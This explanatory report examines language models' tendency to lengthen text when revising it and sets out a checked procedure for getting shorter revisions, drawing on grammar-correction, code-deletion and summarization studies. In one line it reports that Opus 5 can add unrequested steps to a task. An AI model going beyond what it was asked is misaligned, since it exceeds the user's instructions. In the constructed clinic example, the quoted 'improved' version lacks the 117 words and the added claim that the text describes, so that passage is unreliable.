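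The August update applied only to the version of GPT-5.6 Sol used for ordinary chats. OpenAI did not change the version used in Codex, its programming product, or in its Work product. Models with the same name can therefore behave differently in different products.

Anthropic's models, by contrast, moved toward longer answers. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8*, that model fits the length of its answer to how complex it judges the task to be. Its successor, Opus 5, writes longer answers by default than earlier Opus models. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* doesn't list answer length among the differences between Opus 5 and the newer Opus 5.5, so the longer default may have stayed.

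If default length is partly a product choice, a measurement of one version is a poor guide to the next, and "language models are verbose" is a claim about particular products at a particular time. The verbosity still affects readers, but it isn't inherent to language models. Z.AI's excess fell from 1,427 characters to 66 in three versions, which suggests that a developer can remove most of it.

These changes may not affect revision, however, because a developer could make a model's answers more direct without changing how it edits. In the announcements, developers describe answers to questions and don't promise shorter revisions of a user's draft.

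### One trait or several habits

The main argument for a single underlying trait is that different kinds of lengthening could share a cause. If preference training rewards length, it could lengthen every kind of output. Opus 5 seems to fit this, because Anthropic reports that its answers, its progress updates and the documents it writes are all longer than those of earlier models. It can also add unrequested steps to a task.

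Lengthening text in revision may be a separate habit from general verbosity, because a model learns each task partly from different examples. The editing examples may favour longer text even if the examples for factual questions don't. GPT-5's results fit this view, since it gave very terse answers to factual questions but not to unclear prompts. Anthropic also recommends one instruction for shortening Opus 5's chat answers and another for shortening its documents, which suggests that the lengths of the two don't always change together.

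A direct test would measure the same models on answering and revising. YapBench has no revision task, and the revision experiments didn't measure excess length in answers. But several models appear in both, so their results can be compared. The bracketed numbers in the table are the models' overall YapBench scores.

| Revision task | Terser in answers | Wordier in answers | Which lengthened text more |
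|---|---|---|---|
| Edit its "own" summary | GPT-3.5 Turbo (23) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (200) | Claude: 41% of summaries, against 2% |
| Edit "someone else's" summary | GPT-3.5 Turbo (23) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (200) | About equal: 38% and 39% |
| "Improve" a 76-word summary | GPT-4 (51) | GPT-4o (167) | About equal: 96% and 99%, but GPT-4 added more words |
| Make a message more professional | Llama-3.1-8B (316) | Qwen3-14B (558) | Llama: typically by 51%, against 5% |
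| Rewrite an abstract from bullet points | GPT-5 (101) | Llama 4 Maverick (343) | GPT-5: 21 of 40 abstracts, against 7 |

The model with wordier answers clearly lengthened text more in only one of the five comparisons. In two others, the models lengthened text about equally often, and in the remaining two, the model with terser answers lengthened it more. GPT-4 had the third-lowest score in YapBench, yet it lengthened nearly every summary it was asked to improve.

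This is weak evidence, because there are only five comparisons and the studies may have used different versions of a model under the same name. The prompt for the abstracts also asked the models to expand their notes. Still, the results give no reason to expect that a model that gives short answers will write short revisions.

Comparing models with each other also can't detect a tendency they all share. If preference training made every model 20 percent wordier at everything, their ranking would stay the same. The differences between models look mostly specific to the task, but the models may also share a general tendency to write more.

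OpenAI's two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol would allow a better test. OpenAI tuned the chat version for more focused answers and left the other unchanged. A researcher could ask both to answer the same questions and revise the same drafts. If the chat version's revisions are shorter as well as its answers, a general habit of verbosity probably affects both. If only its answers are shorter, lengthening drafts is probably a separate habit.

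## How to get a shorter revision and check it

No study seems to have tested a complete procedure for getting a shorter revision from a model. There is evidence for most of the separate steps, though much of it comes from grammar correction and computer code rather than from cutting prose. In order, the steps are:

1. Decide whether the draft needs cutting or more content.
2. Name the operation, such as "cut" or "fix only the grammar", instead of asking for an improvement.
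3. Set a target length and count the words outside the model.
4. Ask for a list of deletions, or for tracked changes, instead of a new text.
5. Compare the result with the original, claim by claim.
6. Set a limit on the number of rounds and keep to it.

### Cutting or content

Before asking a model to "improve" a draft, the writer has to decide whether it has too much in it or too little, because the word could mean either cutting or adding. Many drafts have both problems. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) had 18 trained creative writers edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The paragraphs averaged 205 words, and most were fiction. The writers made 8,035 edits and gave a reason for each.

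| Reason for the edit | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | 28% |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | 18% |
| Cliché | 17% |
| Lack of detail, purple prose or inconsistent tense | 17% together |

Fixing unnecessary exposition means cutting, and fixing a lack of detail usually means adding words. Both problems were about as common in the paragraphs the writers rated highly as in those they rated poorly, but clichés and awkward phrases became less common as the ratings rose.

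Of all the edits, 74 percent were replacements, 18 percent deletions and 8 percent insertions. An edit counted as a deletion if it added nothing or made the text at least 40 characters shorter, and as an insertion if it removed nothing or made the text at least 40 characters longer. Many of the replacements must therefore have changed the length too, by fewer than 40 characters.

Experts disagree about what to cut. When three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one made 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others made about six. All three marked a phrase about numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One shortened it to "The numbers stared back", another replaced it with a slightly longer image, and the third deleted it.

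Models can help find passages worth changing. The passages they marked overlapped with a writer's choices nearly as much as two writers' choices overlapped (0.46 against 0.57, where 1 is complete overlap). Twelve of the writers then ranked three versions of a paragraph without knowing who had edited each one. The version edited by a writer had an average rank of 1.5, the one edited by a model 2.0 and the unedited one 2.5. The model's version did no better when a writer had chosen the passages to change, so the model's weakness was in rewriting them.

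The models were best at simplifying. One turned "confusion clouded his understanding like the haze hanging over the park" into "he remained confused". They were much worse at supplying missing detail. When a sentence about a man was too vague, a model added that his eyes were "a deep well of anger and desperation". If a draft lacks content, the writer should supply the facts rather than leave that to the model.

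### Naming the operation

GPT-4 lengthened a summary more often when asked to "improve" it than when asked to "edit" it, which is a good reason to avoid "improve" when asking for a shorter revision. No one seems to have directly compared "improve" and "cut" on the same prose drafts, so the advice to name the specific change wanted rests on indirect evidence.

The best of that evidence comes from grammar correction, where models often rewrite sentences that are already correct. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) attributes this to training that makes models favour fluent text. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) compared an ordinary request to fix all errors with one that said "Make MINIMAL, PRECISE edits to fix errors. DO NOT rewrite or paraphrase." They checked the changes against human corrections. The table shows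 the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Request | Model's changes that matched a human correction | Human corrections that the model also made |
|---|---|---|
| Fix all grammatical and spelling errors | 58% | 51% |
| Make minimal edits, don't rewrite | 70% | 31% |
| The same, with eight examples | 66% | 41% |

The stricter request clearly led to fewer needless changes and more missed errors, though a change that doesn't match a human correction can still be good. Examples recovered about half of the lost corrections. Someone who wants both a grammar check and a shorter text should probably make two requests, so that the limits on one task don't interfere with the other.

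Saying exactly what to leave alone also helps. The most successful prompt for Gemini 3.1 Pro listed what to fix and what not to touch, and gave five examples, one of which needed no change. On a separate test, 82 percent of the model's changes matched human corrections when it used this prompt with 15 sentences per request, compared with about 53 percent when it used the ordinary prompt with one sentence at a time. With the better prompt, the model scored within 0.4 points of the best specially trained model on a combined score out of 100, so careful prompting now works almost as well as training for this task.

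Part of that gain may have come from the number of sentences in each request. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 34 percent of sentences unchanged when Karpo and Chernodub submitted them one at a time, and half when they submitted 120 at once. The sentences were unrelated, so the result may not apply to connected prose, but it is a reason to submit a whole page rather than single sentences.

Asking a model for balance is less useful. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) describes a test in which a model received two corrected versions of a sentence, one with too many changes and one with too few. The prompt marked where the versions differed from the original and asked the model to avoid both faults, but overall performance fell.

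### A target and an outside count

Setting a numerical length target and counting the words outside the model has the strongest evidence of any step. Repeated counting and correction brought most of Llama 3's summaries within 10 percent of the requested length. Choosing the target is harder, because there is little evidence on how much of a draft a model can safely remove.

A writer can choose a target length by cutting the unnecessary words from a typical paragraph by hand and counting what remains. If the writer finds only 10 words to cut in 100, asking for 60 words means asking the model to drop content. That may be the right decision, but the writer should make it knowingly and tell the model which content it can drop.

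### Asking for deletions instead of a new text

A model that returns a whole new text can change any sentence in the draft. If it returns a list of deletions instead, the writer can accept or refuse each one, and the rest of the draft stays as it was. This is a strong practical reason to ask for deletions, but nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of request on prose.

Language models can also fail to cut when they edit code. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 200 tasks in which the only correct edit was to delete code. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 79 percent of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 74 percent, and the weakest model on 18 percent. In most failures, the model left in some code that it should have deleted.

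The researchers then gave five of the models increasingly specific help:

| Help added to the request | Change in success rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| An explicit instruction to delete, without workarounds | −2.5 to +2.5 |
| A pointer to the right part of the file | 0 to +7 |
| The exact lines to delete | +6.5 to +31.5 |

The first row suggests that repeating a request for a removal more forcefully has little effect. It doesn't show that naming the operation is pointless, because the original requests already asked for a removal. Even with the exact lines, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about a fifth of the tasks, now mostly because it deleted too much or added something.

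In prose, a writer who knows exactly which words should go can delete them without a model. It makes more sense for the model to propose the deletions and for the writer to carry them out. A request for this might read:

> Cut this paragraph from 90 words to about 60. List the exact words to delete and leave the rest as it is. Keep all numbers, dates and conditions, and words such as "may", "some" and "only". If you can't reach 60 words without losing a claim, tell me which claim would go.

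This wording is untested. Some sentences can only be shortened by rewording, which a list of deletions can't show. For those, the model can show the old and new versions side by side.

Running the request several times may help separate safer cuts from odd ones. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, generated eight corrections of each sentence and kept only the changes that appeared in enough of them. On a collection with few real errors, the share of Llama 3.1's changes that matched a human correction rose from 20 to 38 percent, but the share of human corrections it made fell from 62 to 33 percent, the same trade-off as with stricter prompts. Using the method for shortening adds another risk, because a model that habitually drops qualifiers will make the same bad cut in every run, and voting will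 keep it.

Training can make a model delete more or less without teaching it how much it should delete. When Ebrahimi and colleagues added about 12,800 deletion examples to a small coding model's training, its success rate rose from 6.5 to 13.7 percent, but the share of attempts that deleted too much also rose, from 10.6 to 16.8 percent.

Language models can delete too much when asked to simplify text. According to *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (2025), a small Qwen model had a deletion rate of 64.8 percent on one set of documents, compared with 47.4 percent in simplifications by people. Training it to edit more like people lowered its rate to 43.0 percent. Models may therefore delete too much when a request suggests that less text is better, even if they delete too little when a request leaves room to add.

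### Comparing with the original

Reading only the new version is a poor check, because people get used to text that reads smoothly. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people edit roughly 150-word drafts by OpenAI's o4-mini until the text sounded like their own writing. The drafts were personal, such as wedding vows and letters of apology. Some people changed the model's wording, while others mostly added passages. The average edit was 77 characters long, but the study doesn't report the total number of words inserted and deleted.

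Some edits were good cuts. One person shortened "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man". Other edits added clichés. People removed 23 percent of the dashes that many readers associate with AI, but they rarely removed "exploring", "guiding" or "understanding", which were far more common in the model's drafts than in the participants' own writing. The edited drafts still scored closer to model text than to the participants' unaided writing on a program that measures style, but the participants thought the edited drafts and their unaided writing sounded equally like them.

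For a shorter revision, the most serious risk is that it claims more than the original did. A sentence usually reads better without "in this sample" or "may", so the loss is easy to miss. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. They looked for three ways in which a conclusion can become broader:

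- A finding about a specified group or number of people becomes a statement about people in general.
- A past result ("was associated with") becomes a present fact ("is associated with").
- A finding becomes a recommendation.

The odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the models' summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves. One abstract reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. It left out the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

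Asking for accuracy usually made the problem worse. The table shows how often a summary of a medical abstract contained a broad conclusion that was missing from the original.

| Model | Ordinary request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Asking the model to keep particular words may work better than asking it to be accurate, because the writer can check whether the model kept them. This is a reasonable inference from these results, but Peters and Chin-Yee didn't test it.

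The study also didn't vary the length of the summaries, so it can't show that shortening caused the broader claims. Some of the changes, such as replacing "was" with "is", save no space. Expert-written summaries of 100 medical articles were not reliably broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in models' summaries of the same articles as in the experts' summaries. A careful writer can evidently shorten a text without broadening its claims.

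The newest models in that study date from early 2025. More recent evidence is less direct, but it also suggests that length is only part of the problem. Models that rewrote scientific abstracts lost some of the numbers, even though most of the rewrites were longer. Pressure to be brief can still remove caution, as it did when a small Llama model was trained with a length penalty.

An automatic check can catch some losses. *ConCISE* tells a model to remove "all non-essential words while preserving the core meaning", then asks a model whether the meaning and all the important entities survived. A check on entities would detect a missing drug or hospital, but "may", "some" and "only" aren't entities, and the judging model could easily rate the core meaning as preserved without them.

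The writer should therefore run the comparison tool in a word processor, which shows every change without relying on the model's summary of its edits. The writer can then search the original for numbers, dates, negatives, conditions and words of doubt, and check that each one appears in the new version. If one is missing, the writer has to decide whether the sentence is still true without it.

### Limiting the number of rounds

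Every further round of revision is another chance to damage the text. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including recipes, subtitles and accounts. They used edits that a second request could undo, such as splitting a ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merging the files back. If the model made no mistakes, the final document would match the original.

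| Model | Similarity to the original after 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |

These edits were much more complicated than cutting a paragraph, and the prompts included documents on related topics that the edits didn't need, so a writer's losses will probably be smaller. The damage came from a few serious errors that carried over into the next edit. A reader who checks a few sentences at random could easily miss them.

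Laban and colleagues found that four OpenAI models did worse on average with tools for reading files, writing files and running code than when they wrote out the document again. The tools were basic, and better ones might help, but the result is a reason to keep comparing versions even when a model edits the file directly.

No evidence supports a particular number of rounds. Two is a sensible limit for a short text, with one round to propose the cuts and one to fix the length or restore something important. If a third seems necessary, it is probably safer to return to the original and apply the cuts already accepted than to have the model revise its revision again. A fixed limit also means that the decision to stop doesn't depend on the model.

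### A constructed example

The following paragraph and its revisions are invented. The original has 90 words:

> In March, the Hill Road clinic began texting patients a reminder two days before each appointment. We wanted to find out whether reminders would reduce missed appointments. Over the next three months, patients missed 8 percent of appointments, compared with 12 percent in the previous three months. The reminders may have helped, but the clinic began offering evening appointments in April, which could explain some of the drop. Only patients with a mobile number on file received texts. We recommend continuing the reminders until September and then reviewing the figures.

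Suppose the writer asks a model to improve it and gets back 117 words, a length ratio of 1.3:

> In March, the Hill Road clinic began texting patients a reminder two days before each appointment to find out whether this would reduce missed appointments. Over the next three months, patients missed 8 percent of appointments, compared with 12 percent in the previous three months. The reminders may have helped, but the clinic also began offering evening appointments in April, which could explain some of the drop. Only patients with a mobile number on file received texts. We recommend continuing the reminders until September and then reviewing the figures.

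The additions contain only one new factual claim, that missed appointments are a common challenge for clinics everywhere, and nothing in the original supports it. The writer discards this version, goes back to the original and asks for deletions to bring it to about 60 words. After applying them and repairing a few sentences, the writer has exactly 60:

> In March, the Hill Road clinic began texting reminders two days before appointments. Over three months, patients missed 8 percent of appointments, down from 12 percent. The reminders may have helped, but new evening appointments could explain some of the drop. Only patients with a mobile number on file received texts. We recommend continuing until September, then reviewing the figures.

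The next step is to compare the claims.

| Claim in the original | In the 60-word version |
|---|---|
| The clinic began texting reminders in March, two days before appointments | Kept |
| It wanted to find out whether they would reduce missed appointments | Lost |
| Patients missed 8 percent of appointments over the next three months | Kept |
| They missed 12 percent over the previous three months | Figure kept, period lost |
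| The reminders may have helped | Kept |
| New evening appointments could explain some of the drop | Kept |
| The evening appointments began in April | Lost |
| Only patients with a mobile number on file received texts | Kept |
| The clinic should continue until September and then review the figures | Kept |

Omitting the clinic's aim does no harm, because it is obvious from the rest. The missing comparison period matters more, because a reader might think the 12 percent came from the same months a year earlier. Adding "in the previous three" after "12 percent" would fix this and bring the total to 64 words.

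Now suppose the model also suggests replacing the three middle sentences with "Text reminders cut missed appointments by a third." That would save 30 words, and the arithmetic is right, since 8 is a third less than 12. The writer should still refuse the change, because the original says only that the reminders may have helped, and it gives another possible cause. The new sentence also omits that some patients never received a text, and it could be read as a claim about text reminders in general.

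If the writer really has room for only 30 words, other things can go first:

> Missed appointments fell from 12 to 8 percent after the Hill Road clinic began texting reminders, but new evening appointments could explain some of the drop.

This version has 26 words. It leaves out the dates, the recommendation and the note about mobile numbers, but it keeps the reason for doubting that the reminders caused all of the improvement.
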